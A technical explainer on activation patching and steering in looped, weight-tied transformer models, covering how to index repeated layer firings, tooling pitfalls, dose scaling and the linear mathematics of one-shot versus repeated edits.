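# Activation patching and steering in weight-tied recurrent models

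## What is a weight-tied recurrent model, and what does it mean to patch or steer one?

A weight-tied recurrent model, or looped model, is a neural network that applies the same block of layers, with the same weights, several times in one forward computation. Each application of the block is called a pass, loop, iteration or recurrence; this report uses "pass". The model's state is the set of hidden vectors that one pass outputs and the next takes as input. The design is attractive because repeating the block adds computation without adding stored weights.

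Activation patching and steering both edit a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Patching copies activations from one run into another to test what they cause. Steering changes activations using a chosen vector or map to change the model's behaviour. In an ordinary network each layer runs once, so an experimenter only has to choose where to edit. In a looped model the edited layer runs again on a state that may still contain the edit, so the result can also depend on when and how often the edit is made.

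### From a stack of layers to a loop

The language models at issue are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information between token positions, by a mechanism called attention, and then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer an output head turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. If $h_l$ stands for all the vectors entering layer $l$, an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers computes

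$$h_{l+1} = F_l(h_l), \qquad l = 0, \dots, L-1,$$

and every $F_l$ has its own weights.

A looped model replaces these separate functions with a single function $F$, which is itself a stack of layers, and applies it $T$ times:

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t), \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1.$$

The index now counts passes instead of layers. Sebastian Raschka gives the simple example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a language model that runs its 22-layer stack twice, getting 44 layers of computation from 22 layers of weights. Looped models like this one repeat layers within the computation of a single token, whereas classic recurrent networks carry a state from one word of the text to the next.

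Many looped models keep some layers outside the loop. The layers that run once before it form the prelude, and those that run once after it form the coda. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, give a general scheme for the whole family, which in slightly simplified form reads

$$e = P(x), \qquad h_{t+1} = F(h_t, e), \qquad y = C(h_T).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $P$ the prelude, $C$ the coda and $y$ the output. The vectors in $e$ encode the input and stay fixed while the loop runs.

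Whether $F$ receives $e$ matters a good deal when editing the state. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) sorts looped models by this property. In a carry loop, $h_{t+1} = F(h_t)$, the prompt enters at the start, and later passes can access it only through the state. In a re-read loop, $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, e)$, every pass receives the encoded prompt. An edit that damages the state of a carry loop therefore damages the model's only copy of the prompt, whereas later passes of a re-read loop may be able to use $e$ to rebuild what the edit removed.

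### The models

Most of the evidence comes from two model families. One of them, Ouro, is the plainest form of carry loop. It has no prelude or coda, so each pass runs the entire stack of layers (24 in the 1.4-billion-parameter version and 48 in the 2.6-billion one). Its developers trained it for exactly four passes. Wang and Reid (2026) stress in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* that training applied the output head to the state after every pass, so all four states have to yield a usable prediction of the next token.

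Geiping, McLeish and colleagues describe Huginn, a re-read loop, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Two prelude layers encode the prompt as $e$, and the state starts as random noise. On each pass, a learned matrix maps the concatenated state and $e$ back to the width of the state, and four core layers process the result. After the last pass, two coda layers produce the prediction. At 32 passes, these eight physical layers unroll into 132. The training loss used only the final prediction, and the number of passes varied at random between training sequences, with a mean of about 32 and occasional much longer runs. Geiping and colleagues adopted the repeated input and random start because earlier work had found that together they stabilise the loop and bring it to the same end state from different starting states.

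The other three models appear less often. LoopUS is the ordinary transformer Qwen3-1.7B converted into a loop, Rec-OLMo is a looped version of OLMo-2, and Parcae is a re-read loop with 1.3 billion parameters. The table follows the inventory by Olszowiec and colleagues. An exit gate is a trained component that determines after each pass whether the model should stop.

| Model | Kind of loop | Layers in the loop | Prelude + coda layers | Starting state | Passes in training | Exit gate |
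|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro (1.4B, 2.6B) | carry | 24 or 48 | none | embedded prompt | 4, fixed | yes |
| LoopUS (1.7B) | carry | 25 | 2 + 1 | encoded prompt | up to 20 | yes |
| Huginn (3.5B) | re-read | 4 | 2 + 2 | random noise | random, mean 32 | no |
| Parcae (1.3B) | re-read | 8 | 8 + 8 | random noise | random, mean 8 | no |
| Rec-OLMo | re-read | 6 | 4 + 4 | random noise | random, mean 16 | no |

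The columns are correlated: all three loops that re-read the input also start from noise, are trained with a random number of passes and lack an exit gate. So if an edit fades in Huginn but persists in Ouro, the cause could be the re-reading or any of the other differences. Wang and Reid make the same point about their own comparison of the two.

Controlled training can separate the effects of these differences. Huang and colleagues trained 730-million-parameter looped models from scratch on identical data, changing one design choice at a time. When they added the encoded input to every pass of a model with a looped middle section, its score rose by 6.6 points on BBH-CoT, a set of reasoning tasks with worked examples in the prompt, and fell by 3.6 on the mathematics test MATH500. They also fed the raw token embeddings back into an Ouro-style model on every pass, which turns a carry loop into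 a re-read loop without changing anything else. These experiments measured benchmark performance, but models trained in matched pairs like this would also allow a controlled test of how re-reading affects edits.

Reusing layers across depth goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Deep equilibrium models followed in 2019. Their output is a fixed point of the repeated map, a state that another pass leaves unchanged. Olszowiec and colleagues liken the training of re-read loops to deep equilibrium models because this training also pushes the model towards the same result from any starting state.

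Commercial developers had adopted looping by November 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini runs its twelve middle layers three times, according to the Russian-language news report *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026). The Chinese lab Z.ai announced a 750-billion-parameter flagship, GLM-5.4, that runs a block of its layers twice (Maier, *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, 2026).

OpenAI's position is less clear. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that the company had used "recurrent depth", another name for looping, in part of its Astra model. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's written reasoning legible, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026). The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised more detail on the architecture later. He did say that the depth of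 Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, according to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* That limits how much looping there can be, but doesn't show which layers repeat or how often.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with the matching activation from another run. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and suppose each country's name is a single token, so the two prompts line up position by position. The experimenter runs a looped model on the France prompt and stores the vector at "France" after the second pass. The experimenter then runs the model on the Italy prompt, replaces the vector at "Italy" with the stored one after the second pass, and lets the remaining passes proceed as usual.

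If the output changes from Rome to Paris, replacing the vector at that position and pass was enough to change the answer. If the output stays Rome, attention may already have copied the country to the last word of the prompt, which the patch did not affect, or a later pass may have restored the original content.

Outcomes usually fall between these two, so experimenters need a graded score. Let $\Delta$ be the output head's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", before conversion to probabilities. One common measure is

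$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{Italy}}}{\Delta_{\text{France}} - \Delta_{\text{Italy}}}.$$

With $\Delta$ at −4 on the Italian prompt, +4 on the French one and +2 after the patch, the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75.

In a carry loop, a patch is informative only if it replaces part of the state. If the experimenter replaces the entire state, at every token position, at the end of a pass, nothing from the Italian run remains. The later passes then repeat the French run exactly, and the answer is Paris whatever the state contains. In a re-read loop, the next pass after the same patch computes $F(h^{\text{France}}, e^{\text{Italy}})$, so the answer isn't known in advance. Huginn starts from a random state, so both runs should begin from the same noise. Otherwise the patch can carry over a difference in noise along with the difference in country.

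In a re-read loop, one can also swap the encoded input $e$. Wang and Reid did this in Huginn with three pairs of prompts that differed in one word. From a chosen pass onwards, they supplied the other prompt's encoding without directly changing the state. The final output switched to the other prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the swap began at pass 12 of 16. This suggests that in Huginn the input supplied on the latest passes affects the output more than what the state has accumulated, though three pairs is a small sample.

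### Steering: addition, clamp and ablation

Steering uses a direction, which is a unit vector $d$ in activation space that the experimenter takes to represent some concept or behaviour. A common way to find a direction is to average the activations over prompts that show the behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that do not. Once the experimenter has the direction, making the edit does not require a second run.

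Wang and Reid obtain their directions from the model's own sensitivities. They measure how a small change in the activation $h_v$ at one layer alters the activation $h_w$ at a later one, and average this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix $J_v = \mathbb{E}[\partial h_w / \partial h_v]$. For a token whose vector in the output head is $u$, the direction is

$$d = \frac{J_v^\top u}{\lVert J_v^\top u \rVert}.$$

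To a first approximation, a small push along $d$ raises that token's average score over the prompts more than a push of the same size in any other direction.

The number $h \cdot d$ measures how much of the direction the activation already contains. The usual edits differ in what they do to this number. Addition shifts it by a fixed amount $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d.$$

A clamp sets it to a chosen value $c$, whatever it was before:

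$$h \leftarrow h + (c - h \cdot d)\, d.$$

Ablation removes it, which is the same as a clamp at zero:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot d)\, d.$$

If $h \cdot d$ is 3, addition with $\alpha = 2$ gives 5, a clamp at 2 gives 2, and ablation gives 0. In an ordinary transformer, addition with a well-chosen $\alpha$ can look much like clamping. In a loop, the two can quickly diverge if the edit is repeated after each pass. If the passes themselves left this component unchanged, a second addition would give 7 and a third would give 9, while repeating the clamp or the ablation would change nothing. Real passes do alter the component, so the actual values depend on the model, but repeated additions can accumulate in a way that repeated clamps cannot.

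Ablation can also remove several directions at once. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one, the edit $h \leftarrow h - UU^\top h$ removes the part of $h$ that lies in the subspace they span. In one of Wang and Reid's tests, ablating a single direction had no effect, but ablating ten did. A null result from one direction is therefore weak evidence that a concept plays no part in the computation.

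### What the loop adds

Looping raises three questions that do not arise when each layer runs once. The first is which pass to edit. Layer 20 of the larger Ouro model runs four times, and the content of its activations can change between passes. Wang and Reid gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". Using directions of the kind described above, they could read off only words such as "boots" and "footwear" during the first pass, and "Italy" from the second pass on. An experimenter who ablated the "Italy" direction only on the first pass would have removed little and might have concluded that the model does not use the concept.

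The second question is how often to edit. A one-shot edit acts on a single pass, while a sustained edit acts on every pass, or on every pass from some point on. If each pass brings nearby states closer together (contraction), the effect of a one-shot edit shrinks as the loop continues, and a sustained edit may be necessary to maintain it. Without contraction, a small one-shot edit may last or grow, and the same sustained edit may be far too strong. Choosing only whether to edit one layer on each of Ouro's four passes gives 15 schedules with at least one edit.

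Finally, an edit can change the number of passes. If an exit gate uses the state, a changed state can make the model stop earlier or later. Huginn has no gate, but Geiping and colleagues also ran it with a rule that stops work on a token once successive passes give nearly the same prediction, and an edit can also affect when that happens. The number of passes affects accuracy. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, Huginn with worked examples in the prompt scores between 35 and 42 per cent at 32 passes, depending on how strictly the answers are marked, and zero at one pass. More passes can also reduce accuracy. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran the smaller Ouro model for six passes instead of four, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt fell from 0.605 to 0.580. If an edit changes both the answer and the number of passes, the experimenter has to repeat it with the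 number of passes held fixed to learn whether the edited content or the different number of passes changed the answer.

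## When one layer runs many times, what counts as a single place to intervene?

In the larger Ouro model, "add the vector at layer 7" means adding it four times for each token, once on every pass. The weights are the same each time but the incoming state differs, and *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) found that a shared block's computation depends on that state. Making an edit at layer 7 on the first pass is therefore a different experiment from making the same edit on the third.

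### One index for each firing

The usual remedy is to unroll the loop, which means writing the computation out as one long stack and giving each run of a layer (a firing) its own index. For the larger Ouro model, Wang and Reid use

$$v = 48 \times \text{pass} + \text{layer},$$

counting both passes and layers from zero. Layer 7 becomes firings 7, 55, 103 and 151, and the last of the 192 firings is number 191. Suppose an experimenter wants to patch the vector for "France" into the prompt about Italy at layer 20 on the third pass. The edit belongs at firing 48 × 2 + 20 = 116, at the position of the token "Italy", and nowhere else.

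Huginn's formula has to allow for the two prelude layers:

$$v = 2 + 4k + i,$$

where $k$ is the pass and $i$ the layer within the four-layer core, again from zero. The second core layer on the eighth pass is firing 2 + 4 × 7 + 1 = 31. The coda comes after the last pass, so its index depends on how long the model runs. Its two layers are firings 66 and 67 after 16 passes, but 130 and 131 after 32.

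Papers number these events differently, which makes it easy to be off by one pass. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) counts Ouro's passes from one and its layers from zero, so "layer 8 at loop 3" is firing 104. *The Ignition Index* (2026) treats each whole pass of Huginn as one "pseudo-layer", which gives 36 points at 32 passes instead of the 132 in the full unrolling. The order can differ too. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, Kolokolov (2026) trained small models in which each block repeats on its own before the next block starts, so Ouro's formula would count the firings correctly but put them in the wrong order.

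The third coordinate is the token position. In its patching experiments on small looped models, *Inside the Loop* (2026) replaces states after a chosen pass at just two positions, the one where the answer is read and the first digit of the answer. Wang and Reid edit every position by default. When they clamp a band of 17 Ouro layers on passes two to four, they edit 51 firings at every token of the prompt. The patch at firing 116 replaces only one vector, so the effect sizes of these two interventions are hardly comparable.

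### Where standard tools go wrong

Researchers usually edit activations with a hook, a function that runs whenever a given layer produces its output. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical steering hook for an ordinary transformer, which adds $\alpha$ times a vector to the layer's output at all positions, every time the model generates a token. The same code runs without error on a looped model, but it adds the vector on every pass through the layer. An edit that the experimenter meant to make once per token is made four times in Ouro and 32 times in a 32-pass Huginn.

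A hook can single out a pass if it counts its own firings and resets the count at the start of each forward computation. Wang and Reid get the same result by replacing the model's list of layers with stand-ins that each respond only to their assigned firing. They warn that gradient checkpointing, a memory-saving method that recomputes layers while calculating gradients, triggers the hooks again and makes the count wrong. They also found that Huginn's code runs every pass with gradient tracking off if the caller supplies the number of passes as a single number. Every derivative through the loop is then exactly zero, and so is any steering direction computed from those derivatives.

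Recording has the opposite problem. A standard recorder stores activations by layer name, so each pass overwrites the one before and only the last survives. An experimenter who wants the France vector from the second pass through layer 20 gets the fourth-pass version instead. If an ordinary hook then inserts it, the Italian run receives France's final-pass vector on all four passes. The answer may well switch to Paris, which would look like the effect of patching only the second pass.

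None of these mistakes raises an error, so the code needs explicit tests. Wang and Reid check that each layer yields a different activation on each firing and that the last recorded state reproduces the model's own output exactly. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models*, count how often each normalisation module runs at two different numbers of passes. A module whose count grows with the number of passes is inside the loop. They also run their modified models for a single pass, where the modification should change nothing because it affects only what carries over from one pass to the next. The measured difference was 0.0000 in every case. The same test would work for any edit meant to act between passes.

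Changing the weights does not avoid the problem, because all passes share them. Deleting a direction from a layer's output matrix deletes it on every pass. Models with parameters tied to particular passes are the exception. Those in *Inside the Loop* have an iteration embedding, a learned vector for each pass, and in principle a researcher could alter the one for pass three alone. In Kolokolov's models, learned gates scale the updates on every pass after the first, so changing a gate leaves pass one unchanged but affects every later pass.

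### Which tokens does an edit reach?

Attention adds a further complication. For each token, an attention layer computes a key, which other tokens use to find it, and a value, which they copy from it. During generation, models store these keys and values in a cache to avoid recomputing them. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) formally defines the arrangement with one cache per pass, in which a token on pass $l$ can attend only to the keys and values that earlier tokens produced on pass $l$.

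Suppose an experimenter edits the token "Italy" on pass three. If each pass has its own cache, the edit affects later tokens only from their own third pass onward. Once the altered keys and values are in the cache, every token generated afterwards can attend to them, even if the experimenter has removed the hook. If the experimenter switches on a hook halfway through an answer, the older cache entries remain unedited. Wang and Reid avoided mixing edited and unedited entries by running all their experiments without a cache.

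Other cache designs give the same edit a different reach, so two labs could run the same edit at the same firing and get different results only because their caches differ. Kirin reports a test by Ouro's developers in which the 1.4-billion-parameter model kept one cache instead of four. Keeping only the last pass's entries barely affected performance, while keeping only the first pass's cut its GSM8K score from 78.9 to 18.7. With a single last-pass cache, an edit to "Italy" on pass four would be available to later tokens from their first pass. Kolokolov also trained variants that compute keys and values on the first pass and reuse them on the rest, which raised prediction loss by 0.01 to 0.03 nats. In these variants, an edit made to one token after the first pass can't reach any other token until the next block computes new keys and values.

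### Does a direction found on one pass work on another?

If every pass needed its own steering direction, the work of finding directions would grow with the number of passes. Wang and Reid can partly answer whether every pass does need its own from the matrices $J_v$ they use to find steering directions. Each matrix links a firing $v$ to a later target state. They measured the cosine similarity between pairs of these matrices, where 1 means identical up to scale, and the result depended on which target state they chose.

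| Matrices compared | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|
| Each towards its own nearby target, at equal distance | 0.885 | 0.9991 |
| Each towards its own nearby target, at unequal distance | 0.716 | 0.43 (one pass out) |
| All towards the final output, same layer on different passes | 0.676 | not reported |
| All towards the final output, any two firings | 0.711 | not reported |

Layer 20 has much the same effect on the end of its own pass every time it runs. But its effects on the final output are no more alike from one run to another than those of two layer runs picked at random, so weight-tying has no detectable effect on similarity measured there.

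Both results follow from what lies between the edit and the target. Imagine that one full pass acted on small changes as a fixed matrix $A$, and the part of a pass after layer 20 as a fixed matrix $B$. A change $\delta$ at layer 20 on pass $t$ of $T$ would reach the end of that pass as $B\delta$, whichever pass it was. It would reach the final output as

$$A^{T-t} B\, \delta,$$

which does depend on $t$. In Ouro, 27 layers separate layer 20 from the end of its own pass every time. But 171 firings follow layer 20 on the first pass, and only 27 follow it on the fourth.

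Real layers are nonlinear, so their derivatives also depend on the state, which is probably why Ouro's figure is 0.885 and not 1. If so, the agreement should improve as the state settles, and it does, reaching 0.988 between passes 3 and 4. Huginn's 0.9991 compares maps to the ends of passes 8 and 12.

An experimenter can therefore reuse a direction at another pass if its target moves by the same amount. A direction fitted at firing 31 of Huginn for the end of pass 8 should also work at firing 47 for the end of pass 12. The matrices would no longer match if the target stayed the same. I would still treat this only as a strong hint, because similar matrices don't guarantee similar behaviour after an edit. Wang and Reid used each pass's own fitted map in their edits on Ouro, so they did not test whether a direction from another pass steers equally well.

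Kirin trained probes, which are small classifiers, to rank candidate answers by quality from the activations of a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model with extra reinforcement learning. When tested on pass one, probes trained on pass four did about as well as probes trained on pass one at layers 16 and 24, and slightly worse at layer 8. Probes trained on pass one did poorly on pass four, picking a best answer 11 to 21 percentage points less often than probes trained there. Because probes transferred well in the other direction, this drop alone doesn't show that the first pass stores the information differently.

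Kirin interprets this to mean that the passes mostly share the direction, but that it is weak on the first pass, so a probe fitted there gives a noisy estimate. If so, it is better to find a direction on a late pass and apply it to earlier ones than the reverse. But the first-pass signal is weak enough that at layer 8 the probe beat one trained on shuffled labels by only 6 points. A direction that works well for probing also may not work well for steering. Kirin tried to improve the model's answers by steering along probe directions, without success.

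Attention heads raise a similar problem. A head is one of several parallel attention units in a layer, and researchers often label heads by what they attend to, such as the previous token. If a head changed role between passes, a label based on the first pass would be wrong on the third. Olszowiec and colleagues described each head by eight statistics of where it attends, then divided the change in a head's statistics between passes by the typical distance between different heads. On this scale, 0 means a fixed role and 1 means no stable identity. The eight models they tested ranged from 0.02 for Rec-OLMo to 0.44 for the smaller Ouro.

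About half of that movement was a drift common to all heads, and removing it lowered the figure for the smaller Ouro from 0.44 to 0.24. In the carry loops, the remaining movement was nearly the same on every prompt, so it looks like a fixed adjustment for each pass. Head labels therefore seem safe to reuse across passes, though the team examined only the last layer of each looped block. The statistics also cover only where a head attends, and what it copies from there can change as the state changes.

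### How strong is the same vector on different passes?

Even a valid direction needs a dose. Adding $\alpha d$ to a state of length 10 is a different intervention from adding it to a state of length 100. In the common "pre-norm" design, each part of a layer works on a copy of the state rescaled to a standard length, and adds its result to the original. The layers therefore respond to the state's direction and hardly at all to its length. If $d$ is perpendicular to a state of length $s$, the edit turns the state through an angle

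$$\theta = \arctan(\alpha / s).$$

With $\alpha = 5$, that is about 27 degrees at length 10 and 3 degrees at length 100.

The state's length can grow a lot unnoticed. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, trained pre-norm loops of 44 and 129 million parameters with four passes and no normalisation between them. They applied the training loss after every pass, but normalised the state before the output head. Multiplying the state by any positive number then leaves the prediction unchanged, so the loss at that pass does not directly limit the length. In the smaller model, the state reached an average length of about 39,000 by the last pass. It reached 44 without normalisation before the output head and 17 with an explicit penalty on length.

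In Sharma and Vu's smaller model, each token's state grows to about 2.5 times its first-pass length by pass four. This growth barely affects the model's predictions. When Sharma and Vu rescaled each state to its first-pass length after every pass, the loss rose by 0.0004. But because of the growth, a steering vector of fixed size would be about 2.5 times weaker relative to the state on pass four than on pass one.

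Not all models show such growth. Kolokolov measured growth of about 9 per cent per pass in small models trained on exactly two passes, which would make a fixed vector about 30 per cent weaker on the sixth pass than on the second. In Ouro, growth doesn't accumulate because the model normalises the state at the end of every pass. Viakhirev and colleagues confirmed this per-pass normalisation by counting module calls. They also found that Huginn doesn't apply the corresponding module inside its loop, although its layers contain other normalisations.

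Normalisation between passes changes the edit as well. If a perpendicular vector of length 10 is added to a state of length 10 and the sum is rescaled to length 10, the added component and the original content each reach the next pass at length 7.1. Doubling the added vector to 20 raises its component only to 8.9 and cuts the original content to 4.5. Past a certain point, enlarging the added vector mainly shrinks the original content. A clamp has the same problem, because normalisation changes the clamped value before the next pass receives it. A description of an edit "at the end of a pass" in Ouro should therefore specify whether the edit is made before or after normalisation.

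Switching off the normalisation between passes to make doses comparable can break the model under study. When Viakhirev and colleagues did this in the larger Ouro, keeping the normalisation before the output head, accuracy at four passes on a true-or-false circuit task fell from 0.642 to zero. The state's length never exceeded 2.021 times its value after one pass, so runaway growth does not explain the failure. They conclude that the model needs the loop it was trained with.

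A better approach is to scale the dose to the length of the state. Olszowiec and colleagues did this in their noise tests, where an amplitude of 4 means noise four times as long as the state it disturbs. For a steering vector the equivalent is $\alpha = \rho \lVert h \rVert$, where $\rho$ is a fixed fraction and the length is measured again at each firing. It should also be measured for each token, because an average can hide extreme values. In Sharma and Vu's models with the worst growth, the top one per cent of tokens had lengths above 100,000. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) reports such growth in a suitable way, dividing each token's length after every pass by its length after the first and giving the mean, the median, and the 10th and 90th percentiles. Scaling the dose equalises the initial disturbance relative to the state, but later passes may still shrink the disturbance from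 one firing and enlarge that from another.

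## What does the mathematics predict for one edit and for repeated edits?

When another pass through the loop barely changes its state, a single matrix determines how fast a small edit fades or grows. That matrix gives simple formulas for the effects of one edit and of repeated edits. The assumptions behind these formulas often fail in real models, but experimenters need the predictions to recognise surprising results.

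### One addition

Number the passes from 1 to $T$ and let $h^*$ be a fixed point, so that $F(h^*) = h^*$. In a re-read loop, the encoded input $e$ stays constant for now. Suppose the state is at $h^*$ and an experimenter adds a small vector $\delta$. Over short distances a smooth function is nearly linear, so

$$F(h^* + \delta) \approx F(h^*) + J\delta = h^* + J\delta.$$

$J$ is the Jacobian of one whole pass at $h^*$: the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. One pass turns the disturbance $\delta$ into $J\delta$, a second turns it into $J^2\delta$, and $n$ passes turn it into $J^n\delta$. A vector $v$ added before pass $s$ goes through passes $s, s+1, \dots, T$, which is $T-s+1$ passes, and so leaves

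$$\delta_T = J^{\,T-s+1}\, v.$$

If the state is a single number, so is $J$. With $J = 0.9$, each pass multiplies the disturbance by 0.9, so a unit edit before the first of eight passes shrinks to $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ after the last.

With many coordinates, the outcome depends on the spectral radius of $J$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, distinguishes three cases. If the radius is below 1, small disturbances die out exponentially. If it is above 1, at least one direction grows, and almost every state near the fixed point eventually moves away from it. If it is exactly 1, the linear formula doesn't determine the outcome, and any convergence is slower than exponential.

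Contraction is a stronger property. A map is a contraction if some number $q < 1$ satisfies

$$\lVert F(a) - F(b) \rVert \le q\, \lVert a - b \rVert$$

for every pair of states $a$ and $b$. An edit of any size then shrinks by at least the factor $q$ on every pass, wherever the state happens to be. The loop also has exactly one fixed point, by a classical result called the Banach fixed-point theorem. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, apply this to a looped puzzle solver that scales down its state between passes. If the block can stretch distances by at most $\lambda$ and the scaling factor is $a$, the whole pass contracts whenever $a\lambda < 1$. They start training with a small $a$ but let the model learn its value, because a strongly contracting network can represent fewer functions. So even this model, designed to converge, has no guarantee of contraction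 after training.

### The same addition on every pass

Now add $v$ before every pass. Each pass acts on the new addition together with what remains of the earlier ones:

$$\delta_t = J(\delta_{t-1} + v), \qquad \delta_0 = 0.$$

The first three disturbances are $Jv$, then $Jv + J^2v$, then $Jv + J^2v + J^3v$. After pass $T$ the total is $S_T v$, where $S_T = J + J^2 + \dots + J^T$. Multiplying $S_T$ by $I - J$ cancels every term except the first and the last:

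$$S_T (I - J) = J - J^{T+1}.$$

If the spectral radius is below 1, $J^{T+1}$ tends to zero and $I - J$ has an inverse, so

$$\delta_T \to J(I - J)^{-1} v.$$

The table gives the results for a one-number state, eight passes and $v = 1$. The clamp in the last row holds the state one unit above its resting value.

| Edit | $J = 0.5$ | $J = 0.9$ | $J = 1$ | $J = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add before pass 1 only | 0.004 | 0.43 | 1 | 2.14 |
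| Add before pass 8 only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Add before every pass | 1.0 | 5.1 | 8 | 12.6 |
| Add before every pass, without end | 1 | 9 | no limit | no limit |
| Clamp before every pass | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |

At $J = 0.5$, repeating the addition on all eight passes has twice the effect of a single addition on the last pass. At $J = 0.9$, it has nearly six times the effect. An experimenter who tuned the strength for a single edit on the last pass and then applied it on every pass would overshoot at both values of $J$, but far more at 0.9. The total effect also takes longer to level off when $J$ is close to 1. At $J = 0.9$, eight passes reach only 57 per cent of the limit.

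Labovich measured spectral radii this close to 1, between 0.89 and 0.97, in small sudoku models whose states had converged. At those values, a sustained addition along the slowest direction would eventually be multiplied by between 8 and 32. The calculation has to use the Jacobian of the entire pass, including any normalisation at the end. When Labovich left out that normalisation at the same states, the spectral radius rose to between 4 and 2,130.

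A loop would not stay at a fixed point with $J = 1.1$ on its own, because rounding errors would grow too. The figures in that column are better read as describing a short stretch of computation that enlarges differences, and they hold only while the disturbance stays small.

Eigenvalues can also be negative or complex, so that a disturbance changes sign or rotates from pass to pass. With $J = -0.9$, eight repeated additions leave about −0.27, less in size than the −0.9 from a single addition on the last pass, because successive contributions mostly cancel. Movahedi and colleagues found that their model sometimes circled within a small region without converging, and they traced this to eigenvalues with an absolute value of 1 or more. Their remedy is to move only part of the way on each pass,

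$$h_{t+1} = \eta F(h_t) + (1-\eta) h_t,$$

which leaves every fixed point where it was but turns an eigenvalue $\lambda$ into $1 - \eta(1-\lambda)$. With $\eta = 0.5$, an unstable −1.1 becomes −0.05. A slow 0.9 becomes 0.95, however, so a unit edit before the first pass would leave 0.66 after eight passes instead of 0.43. Damping that stabilises a loop can therefore make some edits last longer.

The same sum appears outside looped models. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) steers a diffusion language model, which generates text by revising a draft over many steps. It approximates the steered quantity $p$ by

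$$p_t = \gamma p_{t-1} + b\alpha + d,$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $b$ the sensitivity to it, $\gamma$ the share of $p$ that persists and $d$ a pull towards the unsteered answer. A constant strength drives $p$ to $(b\alpha + d)/(1-\gamma)$. Since $\gamma$, $b$ and $d$ differ between examples, so does the strength needed to reach a given target. If the most demanding example needs more than the model can take while still producing coherent text, no constant strength works for all of them. The proposed solution is feedback: measure $p$ at each step and adjust $\alpha$.

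### A clamp replaces where an addition adds

A clamp acts as feedback because the change it makes depends on the current value. In the one-number loop, let $c$ be the distance between the clamped value and the resting value. Before each pass the clamp resets the distance to $c$, and the pass turns it into $Jc$. Clamping before each of eight passes therefore leaves the same final distance as clamping only before the last pass. At $J = 0.9$, the first clamp adds $c$ and each later one restores the $0.1c$ lost in the previous pass. At $J = 1.1$, each later clamp subtracts the $0.1c$ gained in the previous pass.

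This argument covers only the component that the clamp controls. Let $d$ be the clamped direction and $P = I - dd^\top$ the matrix that removes it. Clamping before every pass gives

$$\delta_t = J(P\delta_{t-1} + c\,d) = JP\,\delta_{t-1} + c\,Jd.$$

This has the same form as repeated addition, with $JP$ in place of $J$, so effects outside $d$ can still build up. Suppose each pass adds a tenth of the clamped component to a second direction, which keeps 0.9 of its value from pass to pass. With $c = 1$, the component along that second direction reaches 0.57 after eight passes and approaches 1. The clamped component stays at 1 throughout, so measuring it alone would not reveal the buildup.

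A clamp can even destabilise a stable loop. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ 1 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose spectral radius is about 0.71. Left alone, any disturbance dies out. The second coordinate would grow by 10 per cent per pass on its own, but the first coordinate responds to it and pushes it back. Holding the first coordinate constant cuts that response, and the second then grows without limit in the linear model. The same could happen under repeated ablation. So when a model breaks down under a repeated ablation, the removed direction may have held useful content, or it may have been keeping something else in check.

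### Changing the input moves the resting point

In a re-read loop an experimenter can also change $e$. The fixed point satisfies $h^* = F(h^*, e)$. If $e$ changes by a small $\Delta e$, the new fixed point $h^* + \Delta h^*$ has to satisfy the same equation, so to a first approximation

$$\Delta h^* = J\,\Delta h^* + \frac{\partial F}{\partial e}\,\Delta e.$$

Collecting the terms in $\Delta h^*$ gives

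$$\Delta h^* = (I - J)^{-1}\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial e}\, \Delta e.$$

Labovich proves that the effect of a small input change on a long run converges to this expression when the spectral radius is below 1. The effect of a small change to the starting state converges to zero.

A toy map shows how editing the state once differs from changing the input. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) uses $h \to (h+1)/2$, which converges to 1 from any starting state. The 1 inside the brackets can be treated as the input $e$. Adding 1 to the resting state once gives 2, and later passes bring it to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and back towards 1. Raising $e$ from 1 to 2 leaves the state at 1 at first, but later passes take it to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, and it converges to 2.

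If the input changes with $n$ passes left, a loop whose state is a single number covers a share $1 - J^n$ of the distance to its new fixed point. Four passes cover 94 per cent of the distance at $J = 0.5$ and 34 per cent at $J = 0.9$. Wang and Reid's late input swaps in Huginn still switched the answer with only a few passes left, which looks more like the $J = 0.5$ case.

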